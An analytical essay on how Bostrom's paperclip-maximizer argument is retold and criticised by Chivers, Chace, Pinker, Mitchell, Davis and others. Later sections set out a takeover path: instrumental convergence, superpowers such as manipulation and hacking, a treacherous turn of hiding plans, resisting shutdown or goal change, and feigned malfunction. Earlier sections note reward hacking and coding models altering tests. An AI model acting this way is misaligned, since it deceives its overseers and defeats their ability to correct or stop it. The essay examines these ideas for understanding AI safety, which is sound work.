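Soares (2017), in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, had used the cauldron two years earlier in a talk at Google. He was then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies AI safety. He found two faults in the broom's goal. The first is the Midas problem, where the goal leaves out other things Mickey cares about, presumably including a dry floor. The second is that the broom tries to make success as probable as it can, so another bucket might help even when it is 99.9 percent sure that the cauldron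 is full.

The second fault also appears in Bostrom's example of a machine whose goal is to make exactly one million paperclips. A story about a careless order can therefore cover the danger of limited goals if the writer explains why the broom doesn't stop.

*AI* (Chivers, 2019), a book extract published in the *Church Times*, gives part of the explanation. The broom in Chivers's example will do "whatever it thinks is most likely to lead to the cauldron's being full," and for the same reason it would not want Mickey to reprogram it. Chivers names Bostrom among the people who expect AI systems to protect their goals.

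Chivers also makes up a score for Odysseus to show how a goal can be expressed in numbers. Odysseus gets 10 points for reaching home, none for running onto the rocks and one for hearing the Sirens on the way. He can get 11 by having his crew tie him to the mast. The score is incomplete in the same way as Midas's wish, though Chivers doesn't remark on it. It gives no points for the crew's safety, so Odysseus would still get 11 in Homer's story, where none of them gets home.

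Another example in the extract has nothing to do with wording, because the makers get the machine they wanted, one that wins at chess. Paul Crowley, a cryptography engineer at Google, asked Chivers to imagine a superintelligent successor to Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess. The successor's only goal is to win at chess, and it turns Jupiter into a computer so that it can play better.

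One could argue that the chess machine's goal is badly worded too, because its makers should have added "and leave Jupiter alone". Danaher therefore had some reason to treat infrastructure profusion as a form of perverse instantiation. But by that standard, every goal that omits anything people care about is badly worded, and bad wording is no longer a mistake that a more careful person would have avoided.

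By 2023 Chivers was telling a simpler story. Leslie (2023), in *FLASHPOINTS #10*, interviewed him for readers who knew nothing about AI risk. Chivers described an AI that has to rid the world of cancer and finds that launching nuclear missiles is easier than medicine, because no cancer cells remain once everyone is dead. He gave the paperclips as a second example of the same thing. You ask the AI to make them and be as productive as possible, and it uses every atom in the solar system.

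The machine in the first example has only chosen a terrible method, since a cure would meet its goal completely and leave everyone alive. But making as many paperclips as possible would use up the atoms in people's bodies whatever method the machine chose. The interview includes the point that the AI does not care what people want, but its paperclip example does not explain why machines with quite different goals would also seek resources.

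### Chace's short version

Calum Chace, who wrote *Surviving AI*, recommended *Superintelligence* in the interview *The best books on Artificial Intelligence* (Roell). In his short version of the paperclip story, the owner of a paperclip company develops the first AI with human-level ability, and its goal is to maximize production. It notices that people are made of atoms, turns them into paperclips, starts a space programme and converts the universe into paperclips or things that make them.

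Chace credits Bostrom, calls the example a "cartoon", and correctly concludes from it that an AI does not have to hate people to harm them. Unlike many longer versions, his also explains that people can live only in a narrow range of conditions, so a powerful machine could kill them by changing the mixture of gases in the air or taking materials they need. This would apply to many goals besides making paperclips.

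Chace tells the wish story later in the interview, separately from the factory story. In it, a superintelligence with the goal of making all humans happy straps them into little coffins, feeds them through tubes and stimulates the pleasure centres of their brains. This is close to Bostrom's example of perverse instantiation, and Chace doesn't confuse it with the factory. Although he spoke casually, he distinguished the two failures more clearly than Chivers did in 2023.

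Chace differs from Bostrom mainly in thinking that a superintelligence might reflect on the goals people gave it and choose better ones. Bostrom had argued in 2003 that a superintelligence would not deliberately give up its top goal, and he told Ford that this possibility seems less of a concern. Chace presents the idea as his own, so it doesn't make his summary of Bostrom a caricature.

The popular versions compare with the 2014 factory as follows.

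| Version | Who sets the goal | Is it limited? | Why people die | Names Bostrom? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's factory | The AI's designers | No | The machine uses the resources they need | | |
| Chivers's paperclips, quoted in *Star Trek* | Unnamed | No | Every atom goes into paperclips or equipment | No | Serious argument, with the chapters that follow |
| Broom extract by Chivers | Mickey | Yes, one cauldron | An efficient method destroys what people value | Yes | Serious argument |
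| Chivers talking to Leslie | "You" | No | The machine uses their atoms | No | Between a punchline and a serious argument |
| Chace talking to Roell | A company owner | No | The machine uses their atoms | Yes | Serious argument, except that it omits self-protection |
| The Decoder | Unnamed | No | The machine converts the Earth | Yes | Mild caricature |

### Bostrom's own share in the wish story

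Bostrom himself has encouraged the reading that the problem is badly worded instructions. Ford asked him whether the paperclip example was a good description of the alignment problem, the problem of getting an AI to pursue what people want. Ford summarized the example as a system pursuing its objective with superintelligent competence but without considering common sense. Bostrom replied that it was "a stand-in for a wider category of possible failures" in which people ask a system to do one thing, and things go well at first but then get out of control.

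Bostrom then described an AI that runs a paperclip factory. It is dumb at first, and the owner is delighted as it improves. Once it is clever enough, it sees that it could make more paperclips by taking control away from people. Bostrom said that almost any other goal would have the same result if a machine truly maximized it, unless people were "really, really careful about how you specify your goals".

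A writer could quote that last phrase to present the paperclips as a lesson about specifying goals. But the phrase is one clause in a sentence about almost any goal, and a paraphrase can easily keep the advice and drop the generalization. The reader then learns that paperclips were a foolish thing to ask for, and misses Bostrom's claim that asking for something sensible would not have helped much.

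Chivers's and Chace's short versions also leave out the owner's delight and the moment when the factory AI takes control. The delight may be the most useful detail, because if the owner was pleased for years, the instruction worked for years and nobody had a reason to reword it.

### Why the simplification is tempting

Writers have a good reason to prefer the wording story, because something like it happens in real systems. Chivers gave Leslie two examples from a paper that was already several years old. Researchers had used simulated evolution to develop programs for particular tasks. One task was to travel from one point to another. The winning design became a very tall tower with weights at the top instead of developing legs, and it fell over toward the target.

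The other task was noughts and crosses on a huge board. One program played a move trillions of squares away from the real board. Its opponents tried to represent a board of that size, ran out of memory and crashed, so it won by default. In both cases the program met the researchers' target without doing what they wanted.

Heylighen calls the same behaviour reward hacking, in which a system finds a loophole in its scoring and earns the reward without doing the job. He and Chivers compare it to Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once people treat it as a target. Chivers's example is a government that rewards schools for the number of pupils who get at least a C. Schools then concentrate on pupils near the border between C and D and neglect the rest. Teachers know what the government meant, and most care about education, but they still work to the target.

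Readers can compare this with their own experience, which they can't do with a machine that dismantles Jupiter, so an author with a single page for AI risk could reasonably choose it. But these cases support only part of Bostrom's argument. They show that people often set the wrong target, not that a capable machine with a well-chosen target would take over the resources people live on. The researchers could also watch the tower fall over, change the scoring and run the simulation again.

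Heylighen accepts the first part of the argument, that reward hacking is real and that nobody can write down human values completely. But he rejects the second part, that machines would converge on goals such as acquiring resources, because he thinks any realistic formula for scoring outcomes would involve more combinations than a physical computer could work through. Someone who knows only the Midas version could accept that version completely without knowing that this disagreement exists.

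Chivers also gave Leslie a comparison in which bad wording can't be the problem, because nobody gives an instruction. Natural selection favours people who pass on their genes, but people don't directly care about that and instead care about sex and sweet food, which only sometimes went along with having descendants. This is closer to the worry of the LessWrong writer, in whose example Mary might ignore a perfectly precise request for ten paperclips and make mountains of them.

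The cancer and paperclip stories seem to have left a stronger impression on Leslie, because he later asked whether we could just put a basic rule into every AI: "Don't do any harm to humans". The question is natural after a story about a bad instruction, since the obvious fix is a better instruction. Heylighen answers that people disagree about what counts as harm. He asks whether drugs, junk food and abortion count, and whether an AI should refuse to tell people how to get them. Even if everyone agreed on the rule, somebody would still have to build a chess machine that gave the rule as much weight as winning.

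## The objection that a superintelligent machine would know better

Many people who hear the paperclip story reply that a machine clever enough to take the Earth apart would also know that nobody wanted it to. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, lists this among more than thirty reasons people give for not worrying about AI: "If AI is as Capable as You Say, it Will not Make Dumb Mistakes." He compares denying AI risk to denying climate change, which is too harsh on this objection. It is partly right, and versions of it appear in several careful popular books.

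The objection usually runs three claims together. Take Bostrom's example of a machine told to make people smile:

- The machine will understand what people meant. It will know that they were hoping for jokes and not for facial paralysis.
- Because it understands what they meant, it will do what they meant.
- Its designers can use this understanding when they set its goal, for example by telling it to do whatever they meant.

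Bostrom accepts that a superintelligence would understand what its designers meant, but he denies that this would make it comply. He spends much of the later part of *Superintelligence* on whether designers could use that understanding.

### Bostrom's printed answer

In chapter 8, after describing a machine that puts electrodes into people's brains to make them happy, Bostrom imagines a reader objecting that this is not what anyone meant. "The AI may indeed understand that this is not what we meant," he replies. But its final goal is to make people happy, not to do what the programmers had in mind when they coded that goal. He adds that the machine might still want to find out what they meant, so that it could pretend to care until it was strong enough to stop pretending.

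Similarly, a good tax accountant may know exactly what the legislature was trying to achieve with a rule, and this helps her find the cases the rule fails to cover.

Suppose the machine is in a room with ten people and scores one point for each smiling face. It expects jokes to work on six of them and paralysis to work on all ten:

jokes: 6 points

paralysis: 10 points

Now suppose the machine learns more about people and becomes certain that they would hate paralysis. The totals are still 6 and 10, because the formula counts only smiles. But the machine now has a reason not to tell people its plan, since those who object might switch it off.

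Bostrom had separated understanding from motivation as early as his 2003 paper. He wrote that a superintelligence could easily surpass people in the quality of its moral thinking, to the extent that ethics is a matter of working out correct answers, but that its designers would have to specify its original motivations. His warning therefore did not depend on the machine being bad at moral reasoning.

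### Pinker's self-refuting machine

Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, brought the objection to a large audience in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), his book about human progress. Popular Science published an extract as *We’re told to fear robots*. Pinker describes machines that pursue a goal too literally. One floods a town to keep the water behind a dam at the right level, and another turns the reachable universe into paper clips. A machine told to maximize happiness might put everyone on a dopamine drip, rewire people's brains to be happiest sitting in jars, or cover the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiling faces.

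Pinker calls these scenarios "self-refuting" because they assume that people could be brilliant enough to design an all-powerful machine yet foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it. They also assume that the machine could rewire brains yet make elementary mistakes about what people are asking for. Pinker argues that working out what a speaker intends is part of intelligence, and that a robot would respond to "Grab the waiter" by lifting the man over its head only in a television comedy.

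Pinker and Bostrom agree that a superintelligence would understand the request. Pinker's conclusion also requires the machine to act on what it understands, and he gives no argument for that. Earlier in the extract, he even gives a reason to doubt it when he says that goals are separate from intelligence and that "being smart is not the same as wanting something." This is very close to the orthogonality thesis. He uses it to argue that a clever machine would not automatically want power, which is reasonable, but the same reasoning implies that it would not automatically want to be helpful.

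Pinker says in the extract that the ability to choose the action that best satisfies conflicting goals is intelligence itself, not an extra that engineers might forget to install. Someone planning a holiday uses this ability to weigh the price against the weather and the length of the flight, but the traveller already cares about all three. Pinker's point does not fill the gap for a machine that cares only about paperclips, because however good the machine is at resolving conflicts between goals, it has none to resolve.

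In ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?*, Pinker says that a system which pursued paperclips while oblivious to every other goal would be "artificially stupid". Bostrom's machine knows about other goals but gives them no weight. Pinker can define intelligence to include having a sensible range of goals, but a machine that could outplan everybody would be just as dangerous if it didn't meet that definition.

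His better point, at the end of the same sentence, is that no technologically sophisticated society would invent such a system and put it in charge. This argument depends on how engineers work, not on the machine's good sense. Engineers build technology in small steps, design it to meet several requirements at once, and test it before they use it. In a 2015 review of Bostrom's book, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel made the related complaint that Bostrom had treated the dangers of one design, a machine that maximizes a reward, as dangers of AI in general.

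Bostrom answers the point about testing with the treacherous turn. A machine that understood what its testers hoped to see could show it to them whether or not it shared their aims, so a good test result proves less when the machine understands people better. Pinker relies on the machine to understand its makers and on the makers to catch it if something is wrong. He does not discuss how the machine's understanding would make problems harder to catch.

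Pinker quotes Stuart Russell's remark that civil engineers talk about building bridges, not about "building bridges that don't fall down", and takes it as reassurance that safety is already part of the job. Russell could equally have meant that safety ought to be part of the job, and the next year he published *Human Compatible*, a book-length warning about machines with the wrong objectives.

Pinker never names Bostrom in the extract, although he lists Bostrom's institute among those that philanthropists fund to discover new threats. His scenarios also come from several people. Yudkowsky described the galaxy of smiling faces, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who is usually sceptical about AI, suggested the dopamine drip in a 2012 *New Yorker* article, which *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* quotes. As an account of what this group feared, the extract is a caricature,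 because it attributes the disaster to "elementary blunders of misunderstanding", an explanation Bostrom had ruled out in print four years earlier. Pinker's point about testing is ordinary criticism and would be worth answering even if he had reported Bostrom perfectly.

### Mitchell's argument that values come with intelligence

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at Portland State University, makes the argument that Pinker leaves out. Her *New York Times* essay *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'* (Mitchell, 2019), adapted from part of her book *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans*, published the same year, argues against Bostrom and Russell by name. She uses Russell's example of a superintelligent climate system that is given the job of returning carbon dioxide to its preindustrial level and decides to reduce the human population to zero.

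Mitchell thinks such a machine is probably impossible, because the parts of general intelligence can't be separated. In people, reasoning is bound up with emotions, desires and a strong sense of self. Even our irrational biases may help us think flexibly and live in groups. She expects the same of any machine with general intelligence. Its objectives would develop with the rest of its mind as it lived among people, rather than being inserted by someone, and common sense and social judgment would restrain how it pursued them.

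If she is right, a machine that came to understand people as well as Bostrom imagines would also come to share some of their values. That would directly contradict the orthogonality thesis. She introduces the conclusion with the words "I can't prove it, but I believe".

A successful con artist looks like a counterexample, because he knows precisely what people would think of his plans and robs them anyway. Mitchell could answer that even he wants ordinary human things, such as money and admiration, and that no swindler has ever wanted to fill the universe with paperclips. But the only general intelligences known when she wrote were humans, who share an evolutionary history. Their example does not establish whether intelligence requires human motives or evolution happened to combine the two.

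Mitchell borrows an illustration from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter to argue against the idea that a mind could combine human flexibility with all the speed and precision of a computer. In 1979, Hofstadter asked whether a thinking computer would be able to add fast, and answered "perhaps not". Your neurons calculate very fast, but you cannot load your grocery bill into them to add it up. Similarly, a thinking program might have no access to the arithmetic of the chips it runs on.

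Language models fit Hofstadter's guess surprisingly well. A model that multiplies two long numbers in its own text can make mistakes that the chip running it would not. But it can also pass the numbers to a calculator program and get the answer at once, so this limitation protects people less than Mitchell's use of the example suggests.

Mitchell disagrees with Bostrom partly because of his own wording. She quotes his early definition of a superintelligence as much smarter than the best human brains in every field, including "general wisdom and social skills." Bostrom used almost the same words in the 2003 paper. A reader can fairly ask how anything wiser than any human could devote itself to paperclips. By 2014 Bostrom had dropped wisdom from the definition, so Mitchell's objection is stronger against the older version than against the book.

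Mitchell's essay is more an objection to Bostrom than a faithful summary of him. She correctly quotes his phrase about catastrophe as "a plausible default outcome", but glosses it as "humans would be toast", which drops the condition that nobody makes a special effort to prevent it. She also writes that the machine "would lack humanlike common sense", much the same idea that a reporter had attributed to Bostrom in 2014. But Russell's climate system need not lack common sense. Removing everybody might well bring carbon dioxide down, and the system could know this while also knowing that its owners would be horrified. Mitchell does not tell readers that Bostrom had considered a machine that knows what people meant. Her doubt about separating intelligence from values is a fair objection, but this part of the essay is a caricature.

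### Davis's committee of the dead

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, came closest to a practical proposal. He thanked Marcus for comments on his review of Bostrom's book, and the two later wrote *Rebooting AI* (2019). In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, Davis (2014) points out that Bostrom's machine is supposed to be a master manipulator. To manipulate people, it would need to know what they consider moral, because anyone who seems completely amoral is at a great disadvantage. If it can understand human morality, Davis finds it "hard to see what is the technical difficulty" in getting it to follow that morality.

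Davis expects designers to give the machine its values, using knowledge it will have anyway, whereas Mitchell expects values to come with intelligence. He suggests that designers choose a group of admirable dead people, let the machine read their biographies, and tell it not to do anything that most of them would seriously have disapproved of. The people must be dead because a machine could manipulate the opinions of the living. Davis offers this only as a minimum standard, enough to stop the machine from exterminating or enslaving anyone.

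Davis says he would feel safer with a superintelligence guided by the morality of 2014, or even of 1700, than with one that decided what was moral for itself. The choice of people whose morality guides it would matter a great deal, since many respected people in 1700 accepted slavery.

Bostrom had proposed something similar eleven years earlier, in the 2003 paper. He suggested that a superintelligence could work out the real intention behind a request. He also wrote that people could ask it to estimate how they would judge an outcome if they had better memories, more intelligence and a very long time to think. In the next section, he warned that being able to hand over these questions did not excuse carelessness about the machine's top goal. The machine must have the goal of answering the questions honestly and acting on the answers.

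The 2014 book develops this into a family of methods. In one, value learning, the machine starts with a goal it does not fully know and uses its intelligence to learn more about it. Bostrom imagines writing down some values, sealing them in an envelope, and giving the machine the final goal of realizing whatever the envelope describes. The machine cannot read the page, but it can guess what the writer probably wrote and act on its best guess.

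The ten people in the room show what this changes. Suppose the machine's goal is now to do whatever they meant by "make us smile". It thinks there is a 90 percent chance that they wanted cheering up and a 10 percent chance that they wanted smiling faces by any means. Jokes are worth 6 points either way. Paralysis is worth 10 points if they only wanted the faces and minus 100 if they wanted cheering up:

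jokes: 6

paralysis: (0.1 × 10) + (0.9 × −100) = −89

Knowledge about people now affects the score, which it did not do when the machine was counting smiles. The machine even has a reason to ask. If a question costs a tenth of a point and people answer it truthfully, the machine can choose paralysis in the one case and jokes in the other:

asking first: (0.1 × 10) + (0.9 × 6) − 0.1 = 6.3

The arithmetic is easy because the phrase "whatever they meant" leaves the difficult decisions unspecified. Somebody has to express that meaning in a form a machine can use, and decide whose meaning counts and when. If the goal depends on what people say they want tomorrow, the machine could score well by changing what they say. To prevent this, Bostrom puts the values in a sealed envelope, and Davis chooses judges who are already dead.

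The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares worked, published a reply to Davis titled *Davis on AI capability and motivation*. It cites Bostrom's requirement that the source of the machine's values be "an object at a particular time" and describes this as a general version of Davis's idea. The reply also raises two problems for the idea.

One reply to this objection is that a machine can understand human morality without adopting it, just as you can understand what a stranger wants without wanting it yourself. This reply alone does not refute Davis's argument, since he expects designers to make the machine adopt that morality too.

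Another problem is when the designers would take the machine's advice. Suppose they want it to do what Gandhi would have wanted. If they write the instruction before the machine is intelligent, they must define "Gandhi" and "preference" in code themselves, and they will probably make mistakes. If they wait until it is intelligent enough to supply the definitions, they have to trust its answers, and it may already have some other goal that gives it a reason to lie. They would have to solve much of the problem of making the machine trustworthy before they could rely on its advice about how to do so.

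Davis and MIRI also disagree about how hard ethics is for a machine compared with other tasks. Davis thinks a grasp of ordinary human ethics is one of the easier problems in AI. He objects that Bostrom uses the difficulty of computer vision as evidence that ethics is difficult, yet assumes that researchers will solve vision. MIRI answers that people can easily see whether a program is getting better at visual puzzles, but they disagree about ethical questions. It adds that a program with poor vision performs badly, so its makers have to fix it, whereas one with poor ethics may perform very well.

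Bostrom wants to go further than Davis does, because he worries that present-day morality may be mistaken and would like the machine to help find a better one. Davis calls this unnecessary and very dangerous. A machine searching for the ultimate moral truth might conclude, like the king of Brobdingnag in *Gulliver's Travels*, that people are vermin and that a worthier species should replace them. Davis thinks people would be entitled to object even if the machine were right. The two disagree about what to want from such a machine, but most popular summaries omit Bostrom's proposals, including the one Davis objects to.

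Davis's review summarizes the argument mostly accurately. He explains that the machine needs no malice, describes the seizure of resources, and includes the machine that keeps checking its million paperclips, which shorter accounts usually omit. His headings are less accurate. For example, they attribute to Bostrom the belief that achieving intelligence is "more or less easy", which MIRI points out he never says. Davis also leaves out the passage in which Bostrom grants that the machine may understand, although it answers part of Davis's question.

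### Narayanan and Kapoor look elsewhere

Heylighen cites *AI Snake Oil* (2024), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, for the view that maximizing paperclips can hardly be a sign of intelligence. But their case against AI catastrophe hardly depends on this objection. According to Understanding AI's *Six principles for thinking about AI risk*, their main arguments are about how quickly machines can gain abilities and whether people with AI tools could keep up.

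They write that until somebody builds a superintelligence, researchers can only speculate about which techniques would keep it under control, and they do not claim that designers can count on a machine's understanding. In a later essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they say they would rather limit what AI systems have the power to do than depend on the systems having the right values.

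In the same essay, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that saying exactly what one wants will become a bigger part of human work. They point out that anyone who has hired outside programmers knows how much effort this takes. Those programmers are intelligent and share their customers' common sense, but they still need long meetings. Often the customer has not yet decided what the program should do, and even a machine that understood people perfectly could not infer a decision they had not made. It could help by asking good questions, but people would still have to answer them.

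### Whether language models have settled the question

When Bostrom wrote the book, no program could sensibly discuss what "make us smile" means. Today a chatbot can explain that the speaker wants to be cheered up and that paralyzing people's faces into smiles would be a terrible way to do it. Some writers count it against Bostrom that machines could interpret such requests sensibly well before superintelligence.

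Slate Star Codex's *How Does Recent AI Progress Affect The Bostromian Paradigm?* (2016) took up the question before there were capable chatbots. It described two views of neural networks, programs that learn from examples. On one view, a paperclip maximizer might use such a network to recognize paperclips, but its desire to make them would come from some other part, more like normal programming. Progress in recognition would then reveal little about its motives. A biologist might reply that the human brain uses similar cells throughout, and that the parts that handle motivation are not so different from the parts that handle perception. Someone who has worked out how to teach a network concepts may therefore be well on the way to teaching it goals.

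Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, developed the case in a 2023 post on LessWrong. Yudkowsky and his colleagues at MIRI had treated it as very hard for designers to obtain a usable description of what people value, one that could be used to judge how good an outcome is. Barnett did not accuse them of predicting that a superintelligence would fail to understand people. He argued that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, could already judge outcomes about as well as an ordinary person across a wide range of everyday cases, and that anybody could read its answers. He concluded that this part of the problem had turned out easier than MIRI had suggested, though he did not conclude that the whole problem was solved.

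Yudkowsky replied that he and MIRI had only ever been concerned with getting human values into a machine's preferences, which he considered a separate task from getting them into its knowledge of the world. Others defended MIRI along the same lines.

The reply fairly defends the distinction, which Bostrom had also drawn. It does not fully answer Barnett, because designers can use a model's judgments about outcomes when they can read them. For example, they can train another model by rewarding answers that the first model rates as considerate. They could not have done this with the paperclip maximizer's understanding of its victims, which it never expressed.

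Barnett's evidence is also limited, because a judge that is reliable on everyday cases may be unreliable on strange ones, and a powerful machine searching for the highest possible rating will consider many strange ones. The schools in Chivers's example were fine until the government rewarded them for exam grades. In a milder version of this problem, language models used for coding have sometimes altered the tests they were supposed to pass, even though they can explain that the user wanted a working program. In those cases, the model has the understanding that Pinker asked for but still does the wrong thing.

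By 2025 people were arguing about Bostrom's sentence itself. Some critics treated the passage in chapter 8 as a failed prediction because they thought he expected machines to understand people's goals only after becoming superintelligent. Others found this baffling, since Bostrom wrote in that sentence that the machine may well understand them.

Both readings have some merit, because the passage involves two times. The machine understands what people meant once it is powerful. But the programmers wrote its goal in code earlier, when Bostrom assumes they had no machine able to help them with the meaning. Elsewhere in the book he says that they cannot wait for one, because a capable machine will resist changes to its final goal. MIRI had raised the same difficulty with Davis in the example about Gandhi.

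Language models have made that assumption look too pessimistic. Designers can now use a system's understanding of ordinary requests while they are still able to retrain the system, so Bostrom's picture of programmers defining happiness from scratch is out of date. His answer to the objection does not depend on that picture, though. It would be wrong only if a machine that understood what people want would reliably do it.

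Heylighen argues that language models absorb human values along with human knowledge because they learn from human writing, and he concludes that the orthogonality thesis "does not apply to them". This resembles Mitchell's view, except that the values come from human text instead of life in human society. If he means only that such models tend to pick up human attitudes, Bostrom could agree. The orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, and one method of building AI may still produce some combinations far more often than others. Human writing also includes plenty of fraud and cruelty, so a model could learn bad values from it as well as good ones.

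Heylighen also makes a stronger claim that would apply to any intelligence. Every decision has countless possible consequences, and a mind that tried to examine them all would never act. Philosophers and AI researchers call this the frame problem. People get around it by using their values to decide what deserves attention. A thirsty animal looks for water and ignores the shapes of the clouds. Heylighen argues that an intelligence without values would be unable to decide which possibilities to consider.

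This is a good argument against an intelligence with no values, but a paperclip maximizer has one value. Its goal makes steel prices relevant and the plots of novels mostly irrelevant. Heylighen could reply that one simple goal is too little to guide a mind through something as complicated as the world economy, and nobody has built a machine that shows otherwise. But chess programs learn to ignore nearly all available moves without having human values. A machine might learn similar shortcuts for making paperclips, and Heylighen would need to show that those shortcuts must include caring about people.

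His conclusion is more cautious than his remark about orthogonality. He thinks language models have no goals of their own, and that the real difficulty is getting them to answer people in ways that intelligently apply the values they have learned. This problem is much less frightening than the one in Bostrom's book, but designers must still make sure that a model that has learned what people value acts accordingly.

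## How the machine gains power, and which summaries leave this out

A machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, regardless of what people think, is harmless if it has no power. Many short versions of the story don't explain how it gains power. They go from the goal to the destruction of the Earth in a sentence or two, and a sensible reader wonders why nobody unplugs the machine.

In chapters 5 to 8 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom explains how the machine gains power. It has a reason to want power and the skills to get it. It hides its plans while people could still stop it, and eventually it is so far ahead that no rival can catch up. If any of these steps were missing, the story would end differently.

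### From the goal to the takeover

The machine has a reason to seek power because of instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with different final goals tend to share intermediate ones, such as survival and better technology. In his IEET commentary, Danaher calls these shared goals "good tricks" because they help with nearly anything an agent might be trying to do.

Bostrom's 2012 paper gives exceptions to these tendencies. An agent that can get good advice may not need more intelligence of its own. Bostrom also gives the example of the sea squirt larva, which needs less of its brain once it has cemented itself to a rock and digests part of it. An agent might even change its final goal on purpose, so that potential partners can see that it will keep its promises.

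His most important qualification concerns resources. *Instrumental Convergence*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), compares the shared goals to fuel. Drivers have different destinations, but almost all of them need to refuel sometimes. This explains why a machine would want some resources, but not why it would seize the whole supply, since drivers just buy a tank of petrol and leave.

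Bostrom expects a superintelligence to seek unlimited resources mainly when it has no serious rivals and has technology that makes expansion easy. For example, once it can build a space probe that copies itself, it needs to launch only one successfully, and the copies can continue the expansion. An agent without such technology, or with equally powerful competitors, may find that expanding further isn't worth the resources it takes. In his story, the machine therefore consumes the Earth late, after it has more or less taken control.

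Without instrumental convergence, a paperclip machine would use whatever steel its owner bought and let people switch it off at night.

The skills come from chapter 6, where Bostrom describes what he calls cognitive superpowers. *Superintelligence 8*, the online reading group's post on that chapter, lists six:

- intelligence amplification, for improving itself;
- strategizing, for reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition;
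- social manipulation, for winning support and persuading people to let it out;
- hacking, for stealing hardware, money and infrastructure;
- technology research, for military force, surveillance and space travel;
- economic productivity, for earning the money to pay for everything else.

An ability counts as a superpower only if it far exceeds what the rest of the world combined can do. Writing better fraudulent emails than any criminal would not qualify. The machine does not need all six superpowers at the start, because a system that is very good at AI research could build the others. Without these superpowers, a program on a server would have no way to get steel or take over the Earth.

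In the review that proposed a committee of the dead, Davis doubts that more intelligence would bring that much more power. Bostrom argues that a fairly small improvement in the brain gave humans control over other animals. Davis replies that a much larger improvement came before humans appeared and had no such effect. Bostrom expects the gap between a superintelligence and us to be like the gap between us and mice. Davis asks whether it might be more like the gap between elephants and mice, since mice do well even though elephants have much bigger brains.

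*Superintelligence 8* raises the related possibility that humans became powerful because they got better at passing on what they knew, not because each of them was so clever. One member of the group pointed out that human intelligence has changed too little in 20,000 years to explain how much more people can do now. If that is right, a brilliant machine that knew nothing would not be much of a threat. But a machine could start with most of what people have ever written down, so this argument is less reassuring than Davis's elephant example.

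The machine also has to avoid alarming people too early, because an AI that gains power openly gives them time to change the rules. Members of the group discussed an AI that trades shares so well that it ends up with a large part of the world's wealth. One of them objected that governments would close the electronic markets and make buyers turn up in person and sign the paperwork in blood to prove they were not robots.

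In Bostrom's scenario, researchers build a system that gradually takes over the work of improving itself. It then prepares in secret while pretending to be nice, and acts openly only when it is ready. Bostrom calls this shift the treacherous turn. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an extract from chapter 8, explains why anyone who objected before then would look foolish. Earlier alarms have proved false, smarter systems have been safer so far, whole industries depend on the technology, and the new system has passed every test.

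The treacherous turn can begin without deception. Bostrom imagines an AI whose final goal is to make the project's sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by being pleasant, giving useful answers and earning money, so it does these things without pretence. Later it becomes intelligent enough to realise that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would work better. If it is still too weak to do this without being stopped, it hides the idea. Searching the early system for a secret plan would not have revealed the danger, because the AI had not yet formed one.

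Bostrom also describes an AI that lets its makers shut it down because it expects them to build a similar system with a similar goal. It malfunctions in an interesting and reassuring way so that they will trust the next one more.

If the machine could not hide its intentions, people would probably notice the danger while they could still turn it off. Bostrom makes an exception for a machine that already has a decisive strategic advantage, because it doesn't need to hide anything.

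That advantage is the machine's final requirement. Without it, the machine faces governments, companies and perhaps other AI systems strong enough to resist, and it has to bargain with them or fight. Bostrom admits in the 2012 paper that rivalry between superintelligences complicates their reasons for seeking resources in ways that nobody fully understands. People might do very badly in such a world, but a single machine's goal would not decide everything.

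### Russell's coffee robot

Stuart Russell uses a robot told to fetch the coffee to explain why a machine would protect itself. The robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead, so it has a reason to survive even if it doesn't fear death and nobody programmed it to survive. *Terminal Goals and Instrumental Goals*, another part of Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement, adds a truck to the example. To keep out of the truck's way, the robot only has to notice that it won't deliver the coffee if the truck flattens it.

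The same reasoning applies to changing the robot's goal. If its only goal is to fetch coffee and you walk over to tell it to bring tea instead, it has a reason to stop listening before you get there.

The robot example is probably the shortest faithful version of any step in Bostrom's argument, but it covers only one step. Most owners would be glad that their robot avoids trucks. The example shows why a machine might resist being switched off, but a writer who stops there has not shown that the machine would succeed.

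Bostrom's version also differs slightly in that he thinks software would often put preserving its goal ahead of preserving itself, because it can copy itself. If a second robot would bring the coffee anyway, the first has little reason to worry about the truck.

Russell and his colleagues have proposed a remedy, which is to make the robot pursue whatever the person wants while leaving it unsure what that is. Suppose the robot thinks there is an 80 percent chance that you would like coffee, which is worth 10 points. There is a 20 percent chance that you would hate the idea, perhaps because the grinder will wake the baby, and that is worth minus 30. You know which is true and can reach the off switch:

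disabling the switch and making coffee: (0.8 × 10) + (0.2 × −30) = 2

leaving the switch alone: (0.8 × 10) + (0.2 × 0) = 8

The robot leaves the switch alone because you will use it only when the coffee would be a mistake. This works as long as you use the switch sensibly and the robot remains unsure whether you want coffee. If it becomes certain that you do, both options are worth 10 points and it gains nothing by letting you interrupt.

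### Alpha males and sheep

Steven Pinker offered a different explanation of why people expect machines to want power. In a 2014 comment for Edge, a website that publishes discussions among scientists, he wrote that AI dystopias "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence." *Superintelligence 12* quotes the comment at length. Pinker asks why a robot would want to overthrow its masters. He says tyrants and serial killers are products of circuits that natural selection shaped in one species of primate, not of intelligence itself. He finds it telling that people who predict disaster never imagine AI developing "along female lines", able to solve problems without wanting to dominate anyone.

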